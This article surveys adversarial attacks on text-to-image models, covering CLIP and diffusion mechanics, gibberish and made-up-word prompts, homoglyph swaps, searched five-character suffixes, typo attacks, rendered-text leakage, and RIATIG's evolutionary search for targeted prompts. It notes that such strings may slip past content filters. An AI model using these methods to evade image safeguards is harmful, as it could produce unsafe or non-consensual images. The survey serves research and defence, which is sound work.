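# Adversarial prompts against text-to-image models, and R-precision as a measure of what the images show

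## How text-to-image models turn words into pictures, and where an attacker can act

A text-to-image model produces an image from a written description, called the prompt. These models came into wide use in 2022. By November 2026, people were making 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products alone, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

The image does not always show what the prompt seems to describe. Often this is just an error, but sometimes an attacker causes it. An attacker can write an adversarial prompt, which is designed to produce an image that a reader would not expect from the words. They can also modify the model beforehand to include a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen signal in the prompt activates. To tell whether an attack has worked, researchers often use R-precision, which tests whether a search that starts from the image finds the right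 description.

### From a prompt to a picture

A text-to-image system first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "a red cube", which becomes four tokens: "a", "red", "cu" and "be". The paper estimates that the tokenizer of T5, a Google language model that many image systems use, splits about 32% of the words in the captions of MS-COCO, a standard set of photographs. Once split, some words differ only in the order of their tokens, as "housework" and "workhouse" do. The tokenizer also cuts made-up words into pieces from the vocabulary, and the later stages treat those pieces like any others.

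The model's text encoder then turns the prompt into numbers that steer the image. It produces one list of numbers per token. It processes the tokens together, so the numbers for "cu" and "be" can reflect the "red" before them.

The image generator starts from random noise. In the design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the noise fills a small grid of numbers, the latent, instead of a full-size picture. At a reduction factor of 8, one of several they tried, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels corresponds to a grid of 64 by 64. A neural network estimates the noise in the grid and removes some of it, over and over, until the latent of a clean image remains. A decoder then turns the latent into pixels in one pass. To train the network, its developers add noise $\epsilon$ to the latent of a real captioned image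 and adjust the network to shrink

$$\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y))\|^2,$$

the squared gap between the true noise and the network's estimate $\epsilon_\theta$, given the noisy latent $z_t$, the step $t$ and the encoded caption $\tau(y)$.

The words get in through a mechanism called cross-attention. Each location $i$ in the grid supplies a list of numbers called a query, $q_i$, and each token $j$ supplies two lists, a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. What location $i$ takes in from the prompt is a weighted average of the values,

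$$\sum_j w_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}},$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in a query. The better a location's query agrees with a token's key, the more of that token's value flows to that location. The patch where the cube is forming can therefore draw heavily on "red" while the background draws on it very little.

Stable Diffusion, the open model that grew out of this design, also amplifies the prompt. As Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, the network makes two noise estimates at every step, one with the prompt and one without, and then exaggerates the difference:

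$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\text{without}} + \alpha\,(\epsilon_{\text{with}} - \epsilon_{\text{without}}), \qquad \alpha > 1.$$

The formula treats odd text the same way as sensible text, so it also exaggerates any effect a strange token has on the picture. The starting noise differs from run to run, so the same prompt gives different pictures, and one surprising image is weak evidence about the prompt that produced it.

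Many commercial services add checks around the generator. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a language model that reviews the request before it reaches the generator, and a second model that reviews the input text and any input images, then the finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI tested the full system on prompts its staff had designed to provoke policy violations. With one of the two image models in the release, 77.0% of the prompts led to a harmless image, the checks blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% led to a violating image that reached the user. The rate of violating images for the previous release was 1.64%, but the difference is not statistically significant. Because the prompts were deliberately difficult, these figures are not rates for ordinary use.

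### Embeddings, cosine similarity and CLIP

The lists of numbers that an encoder produces are embeddings. An embedding stands for a text or an image, and training places embeddings so that similar meanings lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, a score from -1 to 1 for how closely two embeddings point in the same direction:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

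The formula multiplies the two embeddings entry by entry, adds up the results, and divides by the product of the embeddings' lengths. Suppose, in two dimensions, that a picture of a clock has the embedding (4, 3), the caption "a clock" has (3, 4) and the caption "a bus" has (4, -3). All three have length 5. The picture and the clock caption score (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, while the picture and the bus caption score (16 - 9)/25 = 0.28. Doubling every number in an embedding doesn't change the score, because the score depends only on direction. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries or more, and nobody can tell what a single entry means, but the arithmetic is the same.

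To compare an image with a text in this way, both embeddings have to live in the same space. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, made this practical. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step took a batch of 32,768 pairs and pushed the cosine similarity of the true pairs up and that of all other combinations (more than a billion of them) down. For image $i$ the quantity to minimise is

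$$-\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/T}},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of image $i$ and text $j$, and $T$ is a "temperature" that sets how sharply the model separates good matches from poor ones. A matching term runs from each text to the images. Radford and colleagues started $T$ at 0.07. At that value the clock picture above would favour its own caption over the bus caption by about 16,500 to 1, so modest gaps in cosine similarity can stand for very confident choices.

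Some image generators use CLIP's text half as their text encoder, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, the 2022 version that appears in much attack research. Researchers also use the whole of CLIP to measure how well a finished image matches a description. They embed both and compute the cosine similarity, often called the "CLIP score". R-precision can rank its candidate texts by this score.

The two roles use different outputs. The generator receives a list of numbers for each token, whereas the judge uses one list for the whole text. Two prompts that are similar by the judge's list may still affect the generator differently. As a judge, CLIP is also largely insensitive to word order and weak on relations between objects, according to earlier work summarised by Spingarn and colleagues. It may give nearly the same score to "a white box on a black box" and "a black box on a white box", whichever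 the picture shows.

### How newer generators differ

Before diffusion models, many researchers worked with generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN consists of two competing networks, one that makes images and one that tries to tell them from real ones. "Adversarial" here refers to that competition, not to attacks on the model. A GAN produces its image in one pass, without repeated denoising. Rombach and colleagues note that GANs are hard to train and that their good results came mostly on data of limited variety. An early finding about a text-driven GAN may therefore have little bearing on a model that can draw almost anything.

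Researchers studying attacks then settled on Stable Diffusion, mainly because its code and parameters are public. Zhang, Hu and colleagues report that most attacks and defences in their survey use it, and cite a count of 12 billion images made with it. OpenAI's users now make 12 billion images in three weeks, using a system that works quite differently.

The text encoder has changed most. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) traces the change from CLIP, used in DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion, to T5, used in Google's Imagen, and then to general language models such as Llama and Gemma. In *Qwen-Image Technical Report*, the Qwen Team (2025) chose a model that handles both text and images, on the grounds that its language and visual spaces already line up. *SeFi-Image* (2026) explains a similar choice by the need to handle long and complex prompts, and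 the Microsoft Lens Team (2026), in *Lens*, uses OpenAI's open language model GPT-OSS. The denoising network has also changed, from a UNet, built mostly from image filters, to a transformer, the type of network used in language models.

| System | Text encoder | Denoising network | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | CLIP | UNet | Zhang, Hu and colleagues |
| Stable Diffusion 3 (2024) | T5 and two versions of CLIP | Transformer | Spingarn and colleagues |
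| FLUX.1 Schnell (2024) | T5 and CLIP | Transformer | Spingarn and colleagues |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | Qwen2.5-VL | Transformer | Qwen Team |
| FLUX.2 Klein-4B (2025) | Qwen3 | Transformer | Spingarn and colleagues |
| Lens (2026) | GPT-OSS | Transformer | Lens Team |
| SeFi-Image (2026) | Language part of Qwen3-VL | Transformer | *SeFi-Image* |

It is less clear how much of a richer encoder's output the generator uses. Spingarn and colleagues replaced each word's embedding with an average of that word's embeddings from unrelated sentences where it appeared in the same position. This removed the information about how the prompt's words relate and kept only word meaning and order. With the averaged embeddings, Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and FLUX.2 still produced images that were about as good and as faithful to the prompt, according to a vision-language model that compared them blind. CLIP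 scores showed the same trend. However, the Lens Team trained small models that differed only in their encoder and found that stronger encoders sped up training and improved prompt-following. Both results can be true, since a stronger encoder may simply produce better embeddings of individual words. The first result may not extend to adversarial prompts that rely on unusual strings, as some do. Spingarn and colleagues left misspellings and rare words out of one of their test sets because the models often fail on them anyway.

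Newer systems also tend to alter the prompt before encoding it. Qwen-Image wraps the user's text in a fixed instruction to describe details such as colours, shapes and quantities. Lens has a separate language model rewrite the request in more detail, which the Lens Team calls standard practice now. OpenAI went further and built image generation into its language model GPT-4o, as its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) explains. The "thinking mode" described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) can search the web and reason about the request before drawing. An attacker who tunes a string of characters against Stable Diffusion 1.5 can count on the encoder receiving exactly that string, but on a system with a rewriter, the rewriter may change or remove it first. Older attack results may therefore not carry over to current products, though this does not show that those products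 are safe.

### Where an attacker can act

An attacker can work on the prompt at the time of use, or on the model before its release. In the first case, the attacker controls only the text, and the model is as its developers intended. In the second, the attacker plants a backdoor by tampering with something that goes into the model, and an ordinary user may trigger it later. *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) names two typical sources of backdoors: training data altered to make the trained model misbehave, known as poisoning, and parts or whole models from a third party. Text-to-image models are widely exposed to the second because developers commonly build the generator around a finished text encoder from elsewhere. *Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) treats the two kinds of attack separately, using "robustness" for a model's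 steadiness under small changes to the prompt and "security" for backdoors.

Attackers also have different goals. In an untargeted attack, the attacker only wants to spoil the expected image, so if the prompt asks for a clock, anything but a clock counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the image to show something specific, such as a bus, and the text describing that content is called the target description. Targeted attacks are harder to carry out but easier to score, because the image can be compared with the target description. Zhang, Hu and colleagues use "targeted" more narrowly, for attacks that try to get harmful images past a model's safeguards. Here the term also covers harmless content, such as a bus in place of a clock.

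Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internals, including its parameters, and can calculate how a small change to the input would change the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Wei and colleagues call this the most difficult and realistic setting, and add a grey-box case in which the attacker can also extract the half-finished images from the denoising steps. These categories can overlap. CLIP is public, so someone attacking a closed service built on it could see the internals of that part of the system but not the rest. Only testing can show whether a prompt found using CLIP also works on the full service.

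### Two senses of "unwanted output"

An image can be unwanted because it does not match the prompt, such as a bus generated for "a clock". It can also be unwanted because it is harmful, even if it is a faithful picture of something cruel that the prompt described. Wei and colleagues make the same distinction, reserving "adversarial attack" for incorrect results and "jailbreak" for unsafe ones. Zhang, Hu and colleagues review several attacks that have produced harmful images despite safeguards. The EU's ban on nudification apps applies from 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It prohibits child sexual abuse material and AI-generated sexual or intimate content made without the consent of the person shown, whether or not the image matches the prompt.

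The two senses can conflict. OpenAI counted 77.0% of its provocative prompts as safe because they produced harmless images. Some of those images presumably did not show what the prompt asked for, which is a success for a safety test. If a user asks for a clock and gets a bus, the model has failed, but OpenAI's checks on the request and the finished picture would not be expected to block anything.

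## Why odd or slightly altered words change the picture

People recognise words by their look and skip over small mistakes, but a text encoder works on tokens, which the tokenizer chooses by character codes. If someone replaces the "o" in "clock" with the Cyrillic letter of the same shape, a reader notices nothing, but the tokenizer no longer finds the word "clock" and uses other tokens. A string that is meaningless to a reader can also break into tokens that were common in the training captions. The generator produces an image for any prompt, so it will produce one from those tokens.

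Prompt attacks depend on this difference. People experimenting with DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image model at the time, first reported it in 2022.

### The "hidden vocabulary" of DALL·E 2

When a prompt asked DALL·E 2 for a caption or a sign, the model usually drew something that looked like writing but contained no real words. Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, copied some of this gibberish from the images and used it as new prompts, without access to the model's internals. In their main example, they asked for two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles. One string from the resulting picture produced images of vegetables, and another produced birds. Repeating the request yielded a phrase that seemed to stand for bugs. When they wrote a sentence in which the bird phrase was "eating" the bug phrase, some of the images showed birds eating bugs.

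Daras and Dimakis concluded that the model seemed to have a hidden vocabulary. They conjectured that CLIP's text encoder gives the bird phrase an embedding close to the one for "bird", so the generator receives similar numbers for both.

Some of the early doubts appeared in the paper itself. The bug phrase produced bugs in only about half of the images, and mostly other animals in the rest. Many strings led to unrelated pictures, and finding a reliable one took a lot of experimentation. The experimentation matters because anyone who tries enough strings and keeps the ones that seem to fit will find a few that fit by chance.

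The research analyst Benjamin Hilton tried to repeat another of the paper's examples, in which gibberish from a picture of two whales talking about food had led to pictures of seafood. According to IFLScience's *Text to image AI has created its own secret language researcher claims*, Hilton's first pictures contained no decipherable text, and the string that eventually appeared could have been a garbled "whales". The Independent reported that when Hilton asked for the bug phrase as a 3D render, he got sea-related things. A word in a real vocabulary should keep its meaning when the style changes. But the bird phrase produced birds every time for Hilton, who accepted that there was something to it, though Daras and Dimakis sometimes got flying insects from it when they varied the style.

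### Made-up words

*Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* (Millière, 2022) offered a simpler explanation of why the bird phrase produces birds. CLIP's tokenizer splits the phrase's first word into pieces, some of which also begin the Latin names of two bird families. The encoder may have learned those pieces from captions containing species names. Millière therefore thought the term "hidden vocabulary" might be misleading, and built words deliberately instead of taking them from images.

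One of Millière's methods joins pieces of words for the same thing in several languages. For a clock, the pieces could come from words such as the French "horloge" and the Italian "orologio". Image models learn from internet captions in many languages, even when they aren't designed to be multilingual, so they also learn to associate pieces of foreign words with images. DALL·E 2 drew consistent pictures from joined words for birds, butterflies, lizards, rabbits, cliffs and planes, and some of the words also worked inside English sentences. In the bird example, arbitrary chunks worked just as well as pieces that matched the tokenizer's divisions, so the effect can't be explained simply by one familiar token producing one picture.

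Millière's other method uses invented words that generally resemble real words of some kind but need not contain meaningful pieces. Invented names that looked like Latin species names produced images of living things. An invented German-sounding place name produced images of a typical German or Austrian village, and an Italian-sounding one produced images of an old Italian town. Millière attributes this to letter combinations that are common in a particular kind of word. The method is less precise because it can suggest a category but usually not a particular object.

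Millière also tried the words on DALL·E mini, which, despite its name, differs from DALL·E 2 in design, training set and tokenizer. Some worked on both models. One word that produced butterflies in DALL·E 2 produced mushrooms in DALL·E mini, though a different arrangement of similar pieces produced butterflies in both. Two words meant for birds and lizards produced houses in DALL·E mini. Millière suggests that it may have produced French-looking buildings because the strings look French. If so, DALL·E mini was responding to the overall appearance of the strings, while DALL·E 2 was responding to their pieces.

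The words that worked on DALL·E mini also seemed to work on DALL·E 2, but not the other way round. Millière took this as a possible sign that larger models are more susceptible because they learn more associations, though two models are too few to establish that. Millière's paper gives only a handful of images for each word and no success rates, so it shows that made-up words can work, but not how often a new one would. Millière warns that such strings might get past content filters, as do Daras and Dimakis.

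### Look-alike characters

Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, studied a change that, unlike a made-up word, is nearly invisible to someone reading the prompt. They replaced a single character in an unimportant word, such as an article or a preposition, with a homoglyph, a character that looks the same or almost the same but has a different code. For example, the Latin, Greek and Cyrillic capital A are homoglyphs.

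When a prompt for a sunny city began with a Greek A, DALL·E 2 generated cities with traditional Greek architecture, two of which looked like Athens. When it began with the Scandinavian Å, the model generated cities by the water. In prompts about people, similar character swaps introduced cultural stereotypes in faces, clothing and jewellery.

To measure the effect on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the researchers wrote thirty short prompts about people, buildings and other things that vary with culture. They generated ten images from each prompt with the foreign character inserted and ten without, using the same starting noise. Then they used a version of CLIP to compare each image with a description that names the culture outright, such as "a small Greek town". This CLIP was trained on different data from the one inside the generator, so that the two would be less likely to share the same quirks.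 The resulting measure, Relative Bias, is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{S(\tilde{x}_i,z_i)-S(x_i,z_i)}{S(x_i,z_i)},$$

where $S$ is cosine similarity, $z_i$ is the description that names the culture, and $\tilde{x}_i$ and $x_i$ are the images with and without the character. If the ordinary picture scores 0.20 against "a small Greek town" and the altered one scores 0.25, that pair contributes 25%. The Greek character mainly affected buildings. The Korean one and one used in African languages strongly affected people, and the Cyrillic one had a weaker effect overall.

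Struppek and colleagues traced the cause to the text encoder. CLIP's embeddings of single characters form clusters by script. They took the difference between the embeddings of a Korean and a Latin character and added it to the embedding of an ordinary English prompt. The pictures shifted towards Korean culture although the prompt contained no Korean character. They also found a statistical association between characters from all five scripts and words for the matching cultures. The same test showed no significant association in a version of CLIP trained on about a hundred languages. This suggests that the effect comes from mostly English training data, in which a Greek letter is rare and tends to appear in captions about Greek things. However, the comparison covered only embeddings, not pictures from a generator built on the multilingual encoder.

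The strongest evidence for the encoder's role is that retraining it removed nearly all of the bias. The researchers trained a copy of the encoder to give a prompt with a look-alike character the same embedding as the all-Latin version, then put the copy into the unchanged generator. Image quality barely changed, with a standard measure going from 17.05 to 17.22 (lower is better).

A look-alike character can also remove something from the picture. When Struppek and colleagues replaced one letter in the name of Big Ben, DALL·E 2 drew rainy places without the tower. The cultural effect can fade in longer prompts, and explicit details such as a hair colour can override it. Struppek and colleagues point out that these models favour Western, and especially American, imagery by default, and that users could add a character from their own script to get pictures that better reflect their own culture.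 The associations in these experiments came from ordinary training, but an attacker who plants a backdoor can choose what a look-alike character will do.

### Five added characters

All of these experiments relied on running the image generator and looking at the results. In *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023) asked whether an attacker could find a harmful change to the prompt without running the generator. Stable Diffusion's text encoder is public, so an attacker can use it to find such a change before trying it on the generator.

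Zhuang and colleagues allowed themselves one added "word" of five characters at the end of the prompt. With $x$ for the original prompt, $x'$ for the altered one and $\tau$ for the text encoder, they looked for

$$\min_{x'} \cos(\tau(x), \tau(x')).$$

Zhuang and colleagues used an automatic search to find the five characters that move the prompt's embedding as far as possible from its original direction. Comparing embeddings takes little computation, whereas an earlier attack they cite needed 10,000 queries to the image model for each adversarial prompt.

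The method was tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 20 prompts and 10 images per prompt, and each image was scored by its CLIP similarity to the original text.

| Added to the prompt | Average CLIP score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.277 |
| Five random characters | 0.271 |
| Five characters from the best search | 0.203 |

Adding random characters to the end of a prompt hardly changed the score, so Stable Diffusion is not fragile to every meaningless string. The damage comes from particular strings that are hard to find by accident. The sample is small, but searched characters lowered the score much more than random ones did.

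The effect of an added string can be hard to explain afterwards. One prompt described a black bicycle against a brick wall, and adding five characters turned the picture into something with robots. Zhuang and colleagues suspected a link to the robot film *WALL-E*, since the prompt ended in "wall" and the added string began with E. They tested this by adding only the E, and then the film's name. Neither changed the picture, and the scores were 0.297 and 0.291, close to the original prompt's 0.293. Attaching the E to "wall" with a hyphen occasionally produced a robot, but the average score was still 0.285, compared with 0.217 for the full string. The link to the film may have contributed to the robots, but it doesn't explain why the effect was so strong.

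Zhuang and colleagues also tried what they call a targeted attack, meant to remove one chosen object and keep the rest of the scene. They compared the embeddings of sentences with and without the object and noted which entries changed in a consistent direction. Restricting the search to those entries let them erase, for example, a bicycle while mostly keeping the brick wall behind it. The similarity between the images and the chosen object fell from 0.229 to 0.186, a smaller drop than in the untargeted case.

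### Ordinary typing errors

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) limited their changes to errors a person could plausibly make, which excludes carefully chosen five-character strings. They used typos (such as swapped or missing letters), characters that look similar, and spellings that sound similar. Because the same prompt produces different images on each run, they compared sets of images from the original and altered prompts instead of single images.

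Within these limits, they identified the words that mattered most to the picture, tried several errors in those words, and kept the most damaging. In their main test on Stable Diffusion, with 100 prompts from each of four collections, two or three single-character edits were enough in the typo condition. For one collection, the CLIP score, here multiplied by 100, fell from 27.6 to 23.2. Three human raters also compared the images with the original text. With the more effective of two search criteria, the raters judged between 76% and 86% of the attacks successful. These figures exclude cases in which the altered prompt gave a clearly better match.

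The same study suggests that one careless keystroke does not ruin most pictures. On one set of prompts, with fewer than half of the words altered, the CLIP score fell more than twice as fast under the best searches as under random typos or look-alikes. Gao and colleagues also altered the important words in some sentences by hand, choosing the changes by intuition, and many of the altered prompts still gave correct images. An attacker can choose the most damaging of the errors that a careless typist might make by chance. The 76% to 86% rate applies to errors chosen this way, so it is a poor guide to how often an ordinary typo spoils a picture.

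Zhuang and colleagues place the weakness in the text encoder, but Gao and colleagues concluded that their own attack also affects the diffusion process. They compared searches aimed only at the encoder with searches aimed at the image-making process, and found that the second kind spoiled the picture more for the same shift in the prompt's embedding. However, they measured that shift with CLIP's single embedding for the whole text, which may barely change when a typo alters the per-token vectors that the generator uses. The encoder could therefore still be the source of the problem, with the measurement missing part of its effect.

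### Lettering that leaks into the scene

Image models have become much better at drawing legible text since 2022, but they still make mistakes with unusual requests. *Imag-Eval* (2026) found that when a prompt asked for lettering with a deliberate spelling error, models made a different error instead in 30% of cases. That problem affects only the lettering, but in October 2026 researchers described one that extends beyond it.

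Suppose a prompt asks for a bus station with a large sign that displays a sentence about a leather suitcase. The suitcase should appear only as words. In *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that current models often draw the suitcase as well, which they call rendered-text semantic leakage.

An older paper, *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* (Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2022), similarly showed that DALL·E 2 could use one word in two roles at once. It might draw both meanings of an ambiguous noun, or apply one description to two different objects. Human readers normally give each word one role. In a prompt for lettering, the two roles are the letters to draw and the thing they describe.

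To measure the leakage, Li and colleagues chose 60 targets that the lettering might bring into a picture. Half were local, such as a dog or a red jacket, and half concerned the whole image, such as a watercolour style or a beach at sunset. They worded each target in three ways and placed each wording in two scenes, which made 360 images per model. Software then covered the lettering in each image so that the vision-language model used as a judge could not read the answer. The judge answered two questions about whether the target was visible in what remained, and an average score above 0.5 counted as leakage.

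| System | Requested words drawn legibly | Average leakage score (0 to 1) | Targets that leaked in at least one of six images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | 92% | 0.73 | 98% |
| Nano-Banana-2 (Google) | 94% | 0.67 | 98% |
| FLUX-2-dev | 56% | 0.64 | 95% |
| Qwen-Image | 57% | 0.54 | 92% |
| LongCat | 74% | 0.38 | 72% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 74% | 0.38 | 78% |

The measurement is fairly reliable. When the researchers kept the scene but changed the lettering to something unrelated, none of the scores for the original target passed 0.5. They also rated 1,440 images from the four open models by hand. They agreed with 97% of the judge's positive verdicts, and the judge missed about 18% of the leaks they saw, so the scores are more likely to be too low than too high. The last column calls for more caution, since one leak in six images is enough to count. The lettering was also unusual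 because it described scenes or even gave instructions to draw something. Ordinary lettering, such as a shop sign that reads "Open", gives a model much less to draw.

The two commercial systems drew the key word correctly in 92% of the images with strong leakage, so poor spelling does not explain the effect. The open models often misspelled or omitted the word when its meaning leaked, as if the word had gone into the scene instead of the sign. Objects, colours and settings leaked more easily than exact numbers or camera angles, although the open models also had trouble with numbers when the prompt asked for them directly. Leakage was stronger when the target suited the scene.

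The likely cause is that the words for the sign and the words for the scene are in the same prompt and pass through the same encoder. A reader can tell from the quotation marks that the sentence is only lettering, but the generator receives embeddings that still carry its meaning. In half-finished images from FLUX-2-dev, Li and colleagues saw the content of the scene emerge before the letters became legible, so the meaning of the lettering was available while the model was still laying out the scene.

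Li and colleagues used this timing to partly fix the leakage. During the early denoising steps, they masked the parts of the embeddings that carry most of the lettering's meaning, then restored them so that the letters could form. On 120 prompts built to provoke leakage, the leakage rate fell from 97.5% to 65.0%, and the lettering stayed about as accurate. On ordinary prompts with several pieces of text, the share of words drawn correctly fell from 94% to 87%. The method needs access to the model's internals, and they tested it on only one model.

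Many newer systems rewrite the prompt first, which can remove a meaningless string, but the rewriter has to keep any words the user wants on a sign. Li and colleagues found that leakage can also bring unsafe content into images despite such rewriting. They reported this to OpenAI and Google in August 2026 and had received no substantive reply by mid-September.

### Retests on newer generators

Li and colleagues tested current systems, but most of the older effects have been retested less thoroughly or not at all. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) followed up on the weakness that Zhuang and colleagues found, using Stable Diffusion XL, a 2023 model with two CLIP text encoders. As in the earlier work, the attack had access only to the encoders and could change only a limited number of characters. Even when the limit was one character, images from the standard model matched their captions less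 well than images from a version with encoders trained to be more robust. This supports the view that the encoder is a large part of the problem and shows that training can reduce the problem.

*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) found that general changes in wording and spelling caused only slight instability across a range of newer models. The CLIP score of FLUX-1.1-Pro, for example, went from 32.05 to 32.00. Programs and language models produced the altered prompts, so the result fits what Gao and colleagues saw with hand-made errors but is less informative about an attacker who searches for the worst case. An average CLIP score can also stay almost the same when a few pictures are badly wrong.

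Struppek and colleagues repeated their look-alike test on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Most of the biases were smaller than in version 1.5, and those from the Cyrillic and African characters almost vanished, but the Korean one seemed to grow. Many of today's generators use multilingual language models as their encoders, and the result with the multilingual CLIP gives some reason to expect less bias from them, though this still needs to be tested on the images themselves. No published work appears to have retested the gibberish phrases and made-up words on the systems of 2026, so the evidence for them still comes from DALL·E 2 and DALL·E mini. Millière's mushroom example suggests that a string may not keep its effect from one model to the next.

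## Automatic search for adversarial prompts

Millière made up words by hand, and Daras and Dimakis copied gibberish out of pictures, but neither method reliably produced a particular picture. Zhuang and colleagues and Gao and colleagues automated the search, but mainly to spoil a picture or remove something from it. A targeted attack is harder because the prompt has to produce a specific object, such as a clock, preferably without looking like a request for one.

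### The targeted attack as an optimisation problem

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RIATIG*, wrote this aim as an optimisation problem, with a quantity to make as large as possible and a condition that every solution must meet:

$$\max_{x^*}\; S(G(x^*), y_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(x^*, x_t) > \eta.$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $x^*$ is the adversarial prompt, the only thing the attacker can change.
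- $G$ is the text-to-image model, so $G(x^*)$ is the picture it makes from that prompt.
- $y_t$ is the target image, such as a photograph of a clock.
- $x_t$ is the target description, the plain text that goes with the target image.
- $S$ is the similarity of two images, calculated as the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings.
- $D$ is the distance between two texts, calculated as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings.
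- $\eta$ is a threshold that the distance has to exceed.

Without the distance condition, the best answer would usually be the target description itself, which is not an attack. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 (an invented figure). If the target description is "a clock", the prompt "a clock" is at distance 0 and is excluded, however good its image. A prompt with an image similarity of 0.90 and a text distance of 0.2 is also excluded. If two other prompts have distances of 0.4 and 0.6 and image similarities of 0.80 and 0.70, the first is better, because only image similarity matters once a prompt is past the threshold.

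The formula doesn't require the prompt to make sense, and gibberish can be far from "a clock", so Liu and colleagues had to build readability into the search. The formula also relies on CLIP to measure whether two texts differ in meaning. Several of the published prompts contain a scrambled spelling of the object they are meant to produce. CLIP may place such a word far from the correct one, but a person would probably read it as a typo and guess what the picture shows. Liu and colleagues tested how well the prompts hid their targets using a second text encoder and a language model's estimate of fluency, but neither check shows that the prompts would fool a human reader.

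*Revealing Vulnerabilities in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Attacks* (Zhang, Liu and Wang, 2024) restricts the attacker more than RIATIG does. The attacker starts with an ordinary prompt about something other than the target, and must keep the new prompt similar to the original without using words closely related to the target. In RIATIG, the final prompt can be about anything, as long as it is different enough from the target description.

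### Why the search is hard

Much earlier research on adversarial text dealt with classifiers, such as a program that labels film reviews as positive or negative, where an attack succeeds if it flips the label. A text-to-image model returns a picture without a label or confidence score, so the attacker needs another way to tell whether a prompt is getting closer to the target. A label from an image classifier would leave out much of the picture. Liu and colleagues point out that the label "school bus" omits the colour and size of a blue double-decker and everything around it. CLIP similarity gives a graded score that can reflect such details, which is why their formula compares whole images.

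Words are also discrete. Someone attacking an image classifier can make a pixel slightly brighter and see whether the result improves, but an attacker can't move the word "bus" slightly closer to "clock". Even if the attacker can calculate the ideal change to an embedding, usually no actual token has the resulting embedding.

Finally, small changes to the pixels of a photograph can go unnoticed, but people can see even a one-letter change to a prompt (look-alike characters are a partial exception). The attacker therefore has to use changes that look innocent, such as an apparent typing error or an odd but real word.

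### Evolutionary search

RIATIG's answer to these difficulties is a genetic algorithm, a search method that borrows from natural selection. In one of the examples, the target image shows a clock in a blue sky, and the search begins with a caption about a parked double-decker bus. The search then repeats five steps:

1. It varies the current text to produce many slightly different prompts.
2. It generates an image from each prompt.
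3. It compares each image with the target image, using CLIP.
4. It selects the prompts whose images came closest.
5. It recombines pairs of selected prompts into new ones, which go through the next round.

Recombination can combine the partial successes of two prompts. If one prompt yields something round like a clock face and another yields a blue sky, a sentence built from both may yield a round object in a blue sky. Prompts with better scores are more likely to become parents. The search also alters sentences more often when the best score has barely changed since the previous round, to avoid getting stuck on a prompt that is better than similar prompts but still poor.

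The search selects parent prompts by image similarity alone. It uses text distance to choose which prompts to keep as solutions, but only among those whose images are close enough to the target. A final stage edits the solutions to read more naturally.

The search focuses on the words that matter most to the picture and replaces them with errors a person might make or with words that fit the sentence. Random edits, which lack this guidance, produced no successes in ten attempts on DALL·E mini.

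Liu and colleagues tested the attack on three older GANs with full access to their internals, and on DALL·E mini, DALL·E 2 and a public reimplementation of Google's Imagen without that access. Measured by R-precision, most or all of the ten attacks on each model succeeded. Unlike newer models, the GANs recognise only a fixed list of whole words and treat every misspelling as the same unknown word, so a typing error just removes a word from the prompt.

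### Gradients and repeated queries

An attacker with white-box access can calculate gradients, which measure how much the score would change if each number in the input rose slightly. The white-box form of RIATIG uses the gradient to find the words that most affect the score. For example, if small changes to the embedding of "tower" would change the score a lot, "tower" is a good word to alter.

With black-box access, the attacker has to estimate the same thing by experiment. RIATIG deletes one word at a time, generates a new picture, and calculates

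$$g_n = S(G(x), y_t) - S(G(x_{\setminus n}), y_t),$$

where $x_{\setminus n}$ is the prompt without its $n$th word. If the picture scores 0.80 with "tower" and 0.60 without it, the word is worth 0.20. A ten-word prompt needs ten extra pictures to rank its words this way, before the search has changed anything. Since the starting noise also affects the picture, part of the difference may have nothing to do with the word.

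Queries to DALL·E 2 cost money, and each account got only 15 free credits at the time, so Liu and colleagues ran their search on an open reimplementation of the model and then tried the resulting prompts on DALL·E 2 itself.

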